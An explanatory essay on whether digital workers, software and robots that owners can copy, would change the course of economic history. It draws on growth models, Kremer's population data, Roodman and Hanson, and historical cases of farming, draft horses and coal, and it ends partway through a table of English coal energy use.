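# Could workers that reproduce from different resources than humans change the course of history?

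## What makes digital workers a new kind of worker

A digital worker is software, with a robot body where the job needs one, that can do a human worker's job and that its owner can copy. A program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct is a tool, not a digital worker. A digital lawyer would take the client's call, draft the contract and negotiate the changes, and a firm that wanted a second one would install another copy instead of hiring someone. Economists have mainly studied how such workers would affect growth. The number of people has limited how much the world can produce, and workers made in factories might remove that limit. A larger claim builds on this one: that digital workers would change the direction of economic and political history as well as speed it up.

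Human and digital workers differ first in their resource base, the inputs they need to exist and multiply. Humans need food, housing and parents' time, while digital workers need chips, electricity and materials for data centers and robots. Both sets of inputs depend on land and energy, but the supply of one can change without affecting the other. A new chip factory, for example, increases the supply of chips but not the number of children.

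Raising and training a human worker takes about two decades, while copying a trained program takes only as long as transferring the file, if a chip is available to run it. The main delay is therefore in building and powering the chip and, for physical work, building a body. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) applied this reasoning to "uploads", his word for computer models of particular human brains that are accurate enough to behave as the original person would. Copies of an upload need no upbringing or professional training, so their population could grow as fast as factories can make new brains and bodies, if someone pays for them.

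The useful measure of what a worker costs to keep is subsistence cost, the resources one worker must absorb per period for its population to stay constant. It covers replacement as well as upkeep. For a human, it includes food, shelter and a share of raising a child. For a digital worker, it includes electricity, cooling and a share of the next chip, so a chip that lasts five years adds a fifth of its price to each year's bill. The human figure can't fall below what biology requires, while the digital figure changes with the price of computing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson guessed that the first machine with a human's mental powers might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions and the millionth copy thousands or less. The dollar amounts deserve little weight because this is an old guess about scanned brains, but the pattern, in which most of the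 expense falls on the original, is more believable.

Human workers also have to learn their skills from scratch, even if their parents were surgeons. In the same article, Hanson describes training a few machines intensely and copying the best, so that educating all the others costs no more than a software update.

Investors would decide whether to make another digital worker by comparing what it costs with what it will earn, whereas parents deciding whether to have a child weigh money, affection and custom in proportions that no employer controls. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 working paper, Hanson argues that the legal form hardly matters, because an investor can either own the machine and keep its wages or lend to an autonomous machine that pays off its debt. His uploads would have to agree to be copied, much as a parent agrees to have a child, but a few willing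 uploads would be enough. If most contract lawyers refused and one agreed whenever the copy could earn some modest minimum, a large fraction of all contract lawyers would soon be copies of her.

In their survey of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) liken the arrival of humanoid robots to population growth through immigration. The comparison is a good starting point, but it leaves out how fast the robot population could grow and that its size would depend on how many robots people chose to buy.

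### Three meanings of self-replication

People who discuss machines that multiply often confuse three different things. The first is software that copies itself unprompted, as a computer worm does. This matters a great deal for computer security, but it adds little to an economy's labor, because a program that spreads to a thousand computers without permission is still running on existing machines and displaces whatever they were doing before.

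Digital workers can also multiply simply because firms buy them. A firm that sees a digital bookkeeper earn more than it costs might order fifty. The software doesn't need any tendency to spread on its own, just as office printers didn't need one to become common.

The remaining sense applies to a whole economy whose machines can together build all the machines it needs, from mining equipment and chip plants to the robots that repair them. No single machine has to copy itself. Trammell and Korinek use this sense when they write that fully automated production would let machines "self-replicate", and they measure it by how many machines a machine can build in a year.

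The economic argument requires that people buy more digital workers and that machines can run and expand their own economy without human labor. It doesn't require digital workers to copy themselves unprompted. If owners could order as many digital workers as they liked but every chip plant still depended on thousands of human technicians, the supply of technicians would limit the supply of chips. Even if machines could build everything, that capacity would go unused if nobody was willing or allowed to pay for more of them.

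### The economics of a weaving village

Suppose a village has 100 weavers and 100 looms, and a weaver working one loom makes one bolt of cloth a year. The looms are capital, equipment made to produce other things. A production function is a formula that gives total output from the quantities of labor, capital and other inputs. In the village, output equals the number of weavers or the number of looms, whichever is smaller. Weavers and looms are complements, inputs that each limit what the other can produce. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier and longer version of their survey, give left and right shoes, or bicycle frames and wheels, as the pure case. Substitutes are inputs that can replace each other.

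If the villagers traded a fifth of their cloth, 20 bolts, for more looms, they would gain nothing, because nobody is free to work them. Real economies are less rigid than this, but Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labor today are still complements or at best on the borderline, and that the scarcer of the two limits output. As output grows, investment adds capital but not people.

Now someone invents a machine weaver, a perfect substitute for a human one. A machine weaver and its loom together cost 4 bolts and make 1 bolt a year. The village's 20 bolts of savings buy five such pairs, which raise next year's output to 105. A fifth of 105 buys slightly more than five pairs, and output keeps growing by 5% a year with the same 100 people. Labor has become accumulable, meaning that the village can invest output to get more of it, as it can with machines. At 5% growth, output doubles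 in about 14 years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage approximates the doubling time when the percentage is small.) If the price of a pair falls to 1 bolt, growth rises to 20% a year and the doubling time drops to a little under four years. In one of Hanson's examples, the comparable drop is from 16 years to 18 months.

Trammell and Korinek write the case of perfect substitution as

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K is the stock of capital, L is human labor and B is how productive each person is. A is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. In the village A starts at one quarter, because a pair that costs 4 bolts makes 1. In the long run growth equals A times the fraction of output that people invest, here 0.25 × 0.2, which gives back the 5%.

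The labor share is the fraction of total income paid as human wages. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson put it at about two-thirds in rich countries. Suppose 100 villagers produce 100 bolts of cloth, each earns two-thirds of a bolt, and the owner of the loom takes the rest. If output grows 5% a year, it reaches 1,000 bolts in about 47 years. If each villager's wage stays the same, the villagers still earn 67 bolts in total, but the labor share falls from 67% to under 7%.

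The villagers also need wool. If each bolt takes one fleece and the pasture supports enough sheep for 300 fleeces a year, they can make at most 300 bolts a year, however many machine weavers they buy. The pasture is a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot increase. According to NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the supply of land similarly limited the human population while technology was largely stagnant, and labor became the bottleneck only in the industrial age, when technology advanced and capital accumulated. Scarce labor then led to rising wages, and living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since.

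Machines have taken over human tasks for centuries, but investing in digital workers also increases the number of workers. If the village gets power looms that let each weaver make two bolts instead of one, output rises to 200 bolts once every weaver has a loom. It then stays there until the next invention or the next child, because the looms make each weaver more valuable but don't add weavers. With the machine weaver, the villagers can turn cloth into more weavers for as long as they keep investing and have enough fleeces.

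### Where the idea comes from

Ricardo partly anticipated this idea in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In a chapter on machinery added to the third edition in 1821, the English economist withdrew his earlier opinion that labor-saving machines benefit every class. One of his cases involves horses instead of machines. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would get a greater return if the food of fifty of them went to horses, so he makes the switch. Unless his income grows enough to employ the men as well as the horses, there are now more people than the economy has means to employ. The case is close to the modern worry because a new kind of worker takes over resources that had supported the old kind.

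Ricardo also explained why employers tend to switch to machines when wages rise. More expensive food raises wages more than it raises the price of machines, so machinery and labor are, in his words, "in constant competition". Trammell and Korinek extend this reasoning to argue that as long as machines that can do all work are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. Ricardo assumed instead that people would always be needed to help make and operate machines. He also warned that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad, where it would not employ the country's own workers.

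In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler observed that machinery was already "employed in begetting machinery". But he thought machines would still depend on people to reproduce until they acquired reproductive organs of a kind hardly anyone could yet imagine. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, by Taylor and Dorin, recounts that nine years later, in his novel *Erewhon*, Butler considered the reproduction of machines as a group. He compared a complicated machine to a city or society, pointed to bees that pollinate plants and to ant colonies in which only some members breed, and argued that all but a few machines were systematically produced by other machines. Economists today use the term "self-replication" in nearly the same sense.

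Hanson's 1994 essay replaced Butler's steam engine with a worker. He argued that once factories can make workers, the remaining limits on their number are economic (who would pay for copies) and political (who would try to stop them). In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the long-run future, reduced the idea to a thought experiment about the Duplicator, a device from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever walks in. His copies cost something to make, but they arrive fully grown with the original's knowledge, and their ideas can raise productivity enough to pay for more copies.

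### The argument in steps

Put together, these pieces make an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human reproduction has limited economic growth, because output needs labor and investment cannot quickly produce more people.
2. Digital workers can replace human labor broadly, including the labor that builds chips, power stations and robots.
3. The number of digital workers can follow investment.
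4. No other input becomes a binding limit soon.
5. Therefore economic growth changes regime: the size of the human population stops setting its pace.

The first premise covers two situations. For most of history, economies were Malthusian, meaning that population grew until income per person fell back to subsistence. Incomes rose in the industrial age, but workers stayed scarce.

The second condition is the strictest. If machine weavers cannot dye cloth, and the village's dyers can handle only 200 bolts a year, output stops at 200. So "broadly" has to mean almost "entirely", at least for tasks essential to production.

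Trammell and Korinek offer suggestive evidence for the third premise. They calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human ones, if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months for six years, which no human workforce has ever done. But the condition about software assumes the second premise for research work, so the calculation is evidence only about how fast the hardware can multiply.

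On the fourth, the same survey estimates that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and finds no appreciable rise in that share, which is some reason to think resources are not yet the bottleneck. The word "soon" matters because a fixed factor that the economy cannot do without eventually halts growth. The argument still holds if output can rise far enough first.

The weaker version of the conclusion is that growth might settle at a rate several times today's, and the stronger is that it might become explosive, which in this literature usually means world output growing by more than 30% a year. The five steps do not establish which version is right.

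Anyone who thinks digital workers would change the course of history needs two more claims:

6. Human income and human power would change.
7. The change would last.

Neither follows from faster growth alone. Hanson finds that wages could collapse while income per human rises rapidly, provided humans keep a constant fraction of the capital, so human income depends heavily on who owns the machines. The claim about power assumes that ordinary people have had some influence over employers and governments because both needed their work.

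The seventh claim is about trajectory change, a lasting difference in where history goes rather than reaching the same place sooner. If digital workers bring the world in 2100 to the wealth and institutions it would otherwise have reached in 2400, they have only sped history up by three centuries. To change the course of history, their arrival must have some lasting effect, for instance because their first owners set terms that nobody can later undo.

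## How human reproduction set the pace of economic growth

The argument's first premise is that human reproduction has limited economic growth. For most of history, the population grew more slowly than people can reproduce because most people lacked the food to raise more children. The food supply grew only as fast as farmers cleared new land or found better ways to use what they had. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the population of the United States, where land was plentiful, grew by 2.9% a year in the 1820s, fast enough to double in about 24 years. Between the year 1 and 1800, the world's population grew by only about 0.09% a year, a rate at which it takes roughly 750 years to double.

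### The Malthusian regime

Malthusian economies take their name from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist who described how they work in 1798. Economists now write output in such a world as

Y = A·L^(1−α)·T^α

where Y is output and L the number of people, as before, while T is the amount of land and A now stands for the level of technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how heavily output depends on land. Doubling people and land together doubles output. Doubling the people alone raises it by less, because they have to share the same fields.

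Dividing by L gives income per person:

y = A·(T/L)^α

Now suppose that population grows whenever income is above some level y₀ and shrinks whenever it is below. Population stops changing only when income equals y₀, and that happens at

L = T·(A/y₀)^(1/α)

In this state, the Malthusian regime, land and technology determine the size of the population, and income keeps returning to y₀. That level can be above the minimum needed to survive where custom or law discourages large families.

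*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) calls one third a generous estimate of α. With that value, an invention that doubles A doubles everyone's income at first. Population then grows eightfold, leaving each person an eighth as much land. This halves what each person can produce and returns income to y₀. A plague also raises incomes temporarily, because it leaves more land for each survivor. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and by the same formula the survivors' incomes should have risen by about 14% until births made up the loss. Historians think European incomes did rise.

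In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the Malthusian theory by comparing countries over the years 1 to 1500. Countries with better technology or more productive land had denser populations, but their people were not noticeably richer.

If this is right, a higher birth rate would not have made the preindustrial economy grow faster for long. The population would have recovered sooner after a famine, then run into the same shortage of food. Lasting growth had to come from technology, so human reproduction could have set the pace of growth only if the number of people affected the pace of invention.

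### More people, more inventors

Kremer finds that link in the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Inventing a better plow takes the same effort whether ten villages adopt it or ten thousand. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, then twice as many people come up with twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. In symbols,

growth rate of A = g·L

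where g is how productive each person is as an inventor.

The Malthusian formula turns better technology back into people. A 1% improvement in A supports 1/α percent more of them, or 3% more if α is one third. Population therefore grows 1/α times as fast as technology:

growth rate of L = (g/α)·L

A population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Growth is called hyperbolic when its percentage rate rises with size in this way. A savings account, by contrast, earns the same interest rate whatever its balance. In hyperbolic growth of this kind, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so on paper the population reaches infinity at a definite date.

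The assumption that each inventor always adds the same percentage to technology is strong, since later improvements may be harder to find. Kremer therefore also considers a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount, so a given percentage gain takes more and more inventions. A larger population still grows faster, but less than proportionally. If it is eight times as large, it grows four times as fast.

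In Kremer's theory, the relevant population is everyone who can learn from one another, even if the learning takes centuries, so the theory doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but uses inventions from all over the world.

### A million years of population data

To test the theory, Kremer compiled estimates of world population back to one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 early toolmaking humans. A few of his figures show the pattern.

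| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until his next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

He then regressed the growth rate on the population at the start of each of 37 periods. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points of extra annual growth, with a standard error of 0.026. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as it should under the theory, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

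On that line, a population of one billion grows by about 0.52% a year and takes 95 years to reach two billion. It reaches four billion after another 48 years and eight billion after another 24. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into 191 years.

The 92% overstates the fit, because most of the variation comes from the last two centuries, when everyone agrees that growth sped up. When Kremer gave more weight to the longer periods, whose average growth rates are less erratic, the figure dropped to 62%. But the slope hardly changed, and it was about the same when he used only the data after 200 BC.

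His second test, which doesn't depend on the modern data, compares parts of the world that were cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between them, and people on either side could no longer learn from each other until European ships arrived thousands of years later. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with more land, and so more people to begin with, should have made faster technological progress.

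| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. The Tasmanians had neither tool, and archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools but later generations lost the skill. The people of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would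 be 1 in 120.

Five regions are a very small sample, and land area brings other advantages. A large landmass tends to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, so its people might have advanced faster even without more inventors. Kremer's formula also fits the regions' ranking better than their estimated densities. He chose g/α so that the formula matched the density of the Old World. It then gave 0.034 people per square kilometer for Australia, not far from the estimate in the table, but only 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated density. The Tasmanians' loss of tools may be the best evidence here, because it suggests that a few thousand people can struggle even to keep the technology they have.

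### How rising incomes broke the loop

The model so far assumes that population catches up with technology at once, but people can have only so many children. As long as technology improved by a few hundredths of a percent a year, births could easily keep up. Once progress sped up enough, food and goods began to multiply faster than people could. Income per person then rose and kept rising, and the speed of human reproduction became a separate limit on economic growth.

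Parents then began to have fewer children, even though they could afford more. This fall in birth rates, known as the demographic transition, ended the old pattern in which population rose with income. Women around the world had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures Roodman cites.

Roodman summarizes the economist Oded Galor's 2012 explanation of why birth rates fell. Improving technology made employers want more educated workers. Parents could see that schooling would pay off for their children, but schooling is expensive, so they had fewer children and spent more on each. In the model that Galor built with David Weil, the value of education rises with the speed of technological change rather than the level of technology. That would explain why birth rates did not fall in earlier civilizations that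 were advanced for their time but changed slowly. Kremer adds that when wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time on children.

On Kremer's line, the world's population of nearly eight billion in 2020 should have been growing by about 4% a year, but it was growing by about 1%.

Extra output used to feed more children, so labor could in effect accumulate, though slowly and without anyone planning it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to explain both the long acceleration of economic growth and the steady growth that followed. Over the last 10,000 years labor, capital and technology could all accumulate, and the growth of the world economy accelerated. After the demographic transition extra output no longer produced more people, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.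 In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that when new ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing population. Slower population growth is then enough to explain why economic growth stopped accelerating.

Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, and *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) examines a world in which this becomes the general rule and the population shrinks. Kremer's equation for ideas shows how this would slow growth. Suppose that technology improves by 1% a year at first and the population falls by 1% a year. With fewer inventors, the rate of improvement also falls by 1% of itself each year, to 0.5% after about 70 years and 0.25% after about 140. Over all future time, technology improves by a factor of only about 2.7. If ideas also get harder to find, the total improvement is smaller.

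Under this equation, a stable population would keep making progress, but a shrinking one has only a finite amount of progress left. Jones concludes that living standards stagnate while the population vanishes. Even a society that chooses the best possible policy can get stuck on this path if it adopts the policy too late. The conclusion depends on people being the only source of ideas, which would no longer be true if digital workers could do research.

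### One smooth curve or a few jumps

Kremer's theory has implications for future population growth, which others had extrapolated from past data before him. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two other engineers fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes that they were joking. The population growth rate peaked within the decade instead of continuing to rise as the curve implied.

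Roodman made a more careful attempt, using world economic output since 10,000 BC instead of population. In his model, the growth rate depends on output raised to some power, minus a little for depreciation. The model also includes random shocks at every moment, so a plague or a lucky invention can change the later path of output. Growth is exponential if the exponent is zero and hyperbolic if it is above zero. Kremer's simple theory has an exponent of one. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each time the world economy doubles, its growth rate rises by almost half.

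Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the range that Roodman's model predicts from earlier figures. In the model's projections from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. No economic forecast deserves that much confidence, and Roodman doesn't claim that this one does. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that will start to matter, such as the finite flow of energy from the sun. In a simulation where production uses up natural resources, output climbs steeply and then collapses to zero. He thinks the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

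He also reports where the model fits badly. Output exceeded its predictions by growing margins in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been lower than predicted in every decade since 1960. When the same equation is fitted to income per person instead of total output, it puts the typical explosion before 6600 BC. This is less damaging than it sounds, because income per person barely changed for most of history and the model has no Malthusian regime. But it does show that total output looks smooth partly because most of its growth was population growth.

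Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that growth ever followed a smooth curve that could be extended. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds very little evidence that it had already been speeding up for thousands of years. Most of the early data are close to guesswork. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted a curve to the population estimates up to 1700, his range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, so simple exponential growth, which has an exponent of zero, also fits. He puts little weight on this result because it rests on the same poor data.

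Roodman replied that the range counts against Kremer's exponent of one but not against hyperbolic growth in general, which requires only an exponent above zero. In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a simple calculation in favor of early acceleration. If the world grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which nobody thinks happened. (In Kremer's data, population rose about 40-fold.) But Christiano pointed out that the calculation depends heavily on how many people were alive in the year 1. If better estimates showed that the world only doubled between then and 1500, the implied growth for the earlier period would be 100-fold, which is close enough to the estimates that there may have been no acceleration. He concluded that without the shaky numbers, we are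 mostly left with our prior beliefs. That seems right, so a good fit to the ancient data is only weak evidence for a theory of growth.

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) is the best-known alternative to describing economic growth with a single curve. It divides two million years of world output into a sequence of growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own steady rate and each roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. A new mode starts too small to notice and changes total output only once it has outgrown the old one. If the pattern continued, output in the next mode would double in days or weeks.

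Two past transitions are weak evidence for that number, and Hanson's series relies on many of the same population estimates that Garfinkel criticizes. Roodman also points out that Hanson's formula, taken literally, oddly implies that industry was already growing among our ancestors two million years ago and took that long to become visible. Still, Garfinkel grants that jumps don't rule out another acceleration. After two jumps, it would be strange to assume that growth can't jump again.

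### Whether institutions explain growth better than numbers

Some historians would reject the whole approach because it treats people as interchangeable inventors and leaves out the laws, customs and markets that let some societies put inventions to use. Garfinkel is sympathetic to this objection, noting that modern countries grow at very different rates for reasons that have little to do with their size, and that growth can surge once a country gets rid of bad political institutions. He also suspects that much premodern growth came from clearing land and spreading known crops and animals, and that new inventions contributed less than Kremer's theory requires.

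Christiano cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution as an example of a different kind of explanation. Allen argues that a boom in trade made English wages unusually high, which made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and that England had cheap coal to run them. Population size plays little part in this account. Christiano objects that the more separate causes such an account lists, the more it needs an explanation of why they all arrived together.

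Roodman answers that "technology" in these models already covers institutions, because it stands for anything that lets people produce more from the same inputs. More people can also mean more societies trying different institutions, which others can copy. The definition is fair, but the argument doesn't show that good institutions appear in proportion to population. China's long history as a populous country is some evidence that they don't.

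Kremer's equation multiplies the two explanations together. Institutions affect g, how much each person invents, while reproduction determines L, the population. Neither has much effect without the other, but Kremer's figures allow a rough estimate of L's contribution. During the nineteenth century, growth of income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year, while population grew by a factor of only 1.8. More inventors can account for part of this fourfold increase, but g must have risen as well.

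*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) models growth as depending on both population and the share of an invention's value that its inventor keeps. In the model, more people produce more ideas, which allow still more people, but the increase in inventors' share contributes most to modern growth. A large population is therefore necessary for rapid growth but not sufficient. This seems to me more plausible than explaining growth by either cause alone, given how few inventions an isolated island of a few thousand people produced and how long the most populous parts of the world went without an industrial revolution.

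### What the premise needs from history

The case for digital workers depends on two claims about the past. The first is that population at some time drove economic growth, and the second is that this process stalled because extra output stopped turning into extra people. Neither claim requires ten thousand years of data to fit a smooth curve. The second is well documented, since birth rates fell while incomes rose. The first is secure if it means that most of the increase in world output before 1800 came from more people doing much the same work. It is less secure if it means that larger populations also invented faster, because the evidence for that comes from a handful of separated regions and some very uncertain population figures.

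The two meanings support different hopes for digital workers. Growth like the weaving village's requires only more workers, not new inventions. Anyone who doubts Kremer's account of the past will want separate evidence that more workers would also speed up invention. Karnofsky's thought experiment about the Duplicator relies on the loop between people and ideas, though he calls the historical fit reasonable but ambiguous in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

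The argument doesn't use Roodman's median date of 2047, because his curve describes a world in which more output could still produce more people, and that has not been true for decades. If growth accelerates again, it will be because something has restored that link, and data about ancient populations can't settle whether software will do so. The premise would hold even if every estimate before 1500 were wrong, because firms today still can't speed up the raising of new workers.

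## Earlier cases in which work gained a new resource base

People have often found ways to get more work done without waiting for a new generation to grow up. They fed oats to horses, burned coal in engines and shipped captives across the Atlantic. Thousands of years earlier, farming had let the same land support many more workers. These cases are evidence of what happens when work draws on new resources. For each one, it is useful to know what the new source of work consumed, how fast it could multiply, what changed, and how it differs from digital workers. The Black Death is an opposite case that can serve as a check on the others, because it killed workers and left the land untouched.

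### Farmers and foragers

Foragers eat what grows wild, while farmers replace wild plants with crops, so much more of what a field produces is food for people. Kremer estimates that in 1500 the Old World was far more densely populated than mainland Australia, where people foraged. Rainfall, soil and metal tools explain part of that gap, but foragers have rarely lived anywhere near as densely as farmers.

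Farming families multiplied somewhat faster than foraging families because settled women could have children closer together than women who had to carry infants from camp to camp. Even at 1% growth a year, a thousand people become about 20 million in a thousand years. Farming took around 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain, so the main limit for most of that time was probably how fast people could clear and settle land.

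Farming spread across Europe mainly because farmers moved, rather than because foragers copied them. Archaeologists long disagreed about this, but DNA from ancient skeletons has largely settled the question. Europe's first farmers, from the Balkans to Germany and Spain, descended mostly from people who had farmed in Anatolia, in today's Turkey. The share of local forager ancestry rose over the following millennia as farmers absorbed some of the people they displaced. In Britain, where farming arrived around 4000 BC, the foragers left almost no genetic trace. Around the eastern Baltic, people kept mostly forager ancestry for thousands of years after farmers had settled farther south.

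We can't tell from the DNA how the foragers disappeared. Farmers may have killed them or brought diseases, but the farmers' greater numbers could explain much of the disappearance. If 99 farmers and one forager settle in a valley and their descendants marry freely, the valley's later inhabitants will have about 1% forager ancestry even though nobody was harmed.

The farmers' more productive way of life did not protect them forever. Around 2500 BC, people partly descended from herders of the eastern European steppe arrived in Britain, where the existing population had farmed for 1,500 years. Within a few centuries, about 90% of the island's ancestry came from the newcomers.

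The spread of farming resembles the case of digital workers in that one group could get far more work from a given territory, and that group ended up with most of the land. The comparison fails because foragers could learn to farm, or marry farmers and have children who farmed. Humans can learn to use digital workers, but they can't live on electricity. Early farmers also multiplied for their own and their families' benefit, whereas the number of digital workers would depend on what their owners wanted.

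### Draft horses and the engines that replaced them

Draft animals and people depend on the same land for food. *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2010) estimates that in the 1560s draft animals in England and Wales ate 21.1 petajoules of fodder a year, while people ate 14.9 petajoules of food. By the early 1800s people consumed more than the animals, 41.8 petajoules a year against 34.3. The output of oats rose faster than that of any other cereal, partly to meet the demand for animal power. English farmers grew those oats on fields that could have grown grain for bread, so they faced the same choice as Ricardo's farmer, who gives the food of fifty men to horses.

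Horses also multiplied in response to investment. A breeder could compare the cost of rearing a foal with what it would later sell for, much as an investor would with a digital worker. But a mare has at most about one foal a year, the foal can't do heavy work until it is around three, and every additional horse needs more pasture.

For centuries new technology increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay posted on an online forum, describes two cases in which people expected the opposite. The great age of English canals began around 1750. A horse towing a canal barge can move about 50 times the weight it could pull in a cart, so some observers predicted that transport would need far fewer horses. But people shipped more goods because transport was cheaper, and demand for horses held up. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. Between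 Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

In the United States the number of horses and mules peaked at about 26 million around the time of the First World War, when growing their feed took roughly a quarter of the country's cropland. Then tractors, cars and trucks took over nearly all their jobs. According to the same essay, the horse population was 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below it by 1960. From a peak of 26 million, that would leave about 8 million animals in 1950 and 4 million in 1960. The change was still far from complete in 1940, when most farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and neither horses nor mules.

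Economists often argue from comparative advantage that a worker who is worse at everything will still have something to do, because the better worker's time is limited. The essay uses an example to explain why this didn't keep horses in work. A horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (5 tons over one mile, for example), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer with one of each has three acres to plow. If the horse plows one of them, the tractor saves a fifth of its day and can haul another 10 ton-miles. The horse is useful, but it is worth keeping only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than the horse's upkeep costs for a day. As tractors made haulage cheaper, those 10 ton-miles earned less.

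The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but the cost of a horse did not fall along with the value of its work. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that this was because tractors did not reduce the other costs of a horse, which were stables, vets and the time a farmer spent looking after it.

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the best-known use of the case. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used it to show that labor productivity, usually measured as output per worker, can mislead. Measured the same way, as harvest per horse, the productivity of horses appears to rise as tractors replace them and is highest when only one horse is left. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that workers are getting harder to replace. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he compared workers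 to horses directly and predicted that the human role in production would shrink as the horse's had.

So far, computers have not displaced human workers the way tractors and trucks displaced horses. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has mostly been far below that since. The forum essay treats the prediction of such displacement as a mistake about timing. Computers, like canals and railways, replaced workers at particular tasks and created other tasks, while the tractor and the truck together could do almost everything a horse did. On this reading, the horse's case is informative only about machines that can do nearly all of a worker's jobs, as digital workers could.

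Trammell and Korinek reply differently, pointing out that total inflation-adjusted spending on horses has risen and fallen with technology and taste but has not approached zero. People still pay for racing and riding, and they may likewise keep paying for human nurses, priests or athletes after machines can do the same work. But the number of horses fell by more than four-fifths despite this spending. The continued spending makes it unlikely that demand for human workers will vanish, though it gives no reason to think that most people will have jobs.

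The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks because owners controlled the number of horses. When horses were no longer profitable, farmers bred fewer and sold some for slaughter. Nobody makes that decision for humans, so low wages would not reduce the human population in the same way. Leontief wrote that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and added that in a democracy they can vote. He wanted them to vote for a shorter working week and for public payments to supplement wages. The American manufacturing week had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s and then hardly changed for thirty years.

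Replacing horses freed a great deal of land but didn't noticeably change the pace of economic growth. A tractor still needed a driver.

### Coal and the yearly yield of land

The historian Tony Wrigley called the world before fossil fuels an "organic economy", a term that Campop (2024), a Cambridge research group on population history, still uses. Wrigley explains on the economics website VoxEU that this economy was limited because nearly all useful energy came from recent plant growth, and plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them. Muscles ran on food and fodder, and heat came from burning wood. Even smelting iron required land, to grow wood for charcoal. Producing more iron or wool therefore left less land for wheat, and growth made land increasingly scarce.

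Coal also comes from plants, but its plant matter accumulated over millions of years. Burning it let people use energy without waiting for the land to grow more fuel. Wrigley gives these estimates for England and Wales.

| Period | Energy from coal (petajoules a year) | Coal's share of all energy | Energy per person (gigajoules a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 6.9 | 11% | 20.5 |
| 1700–1709 | 84.0 | 50% | 29.6 |
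| 1750–1759 | 140.8 | 61% | 35.1 |
| 1800–1809 | 408.7 | 79% | 52.3 |
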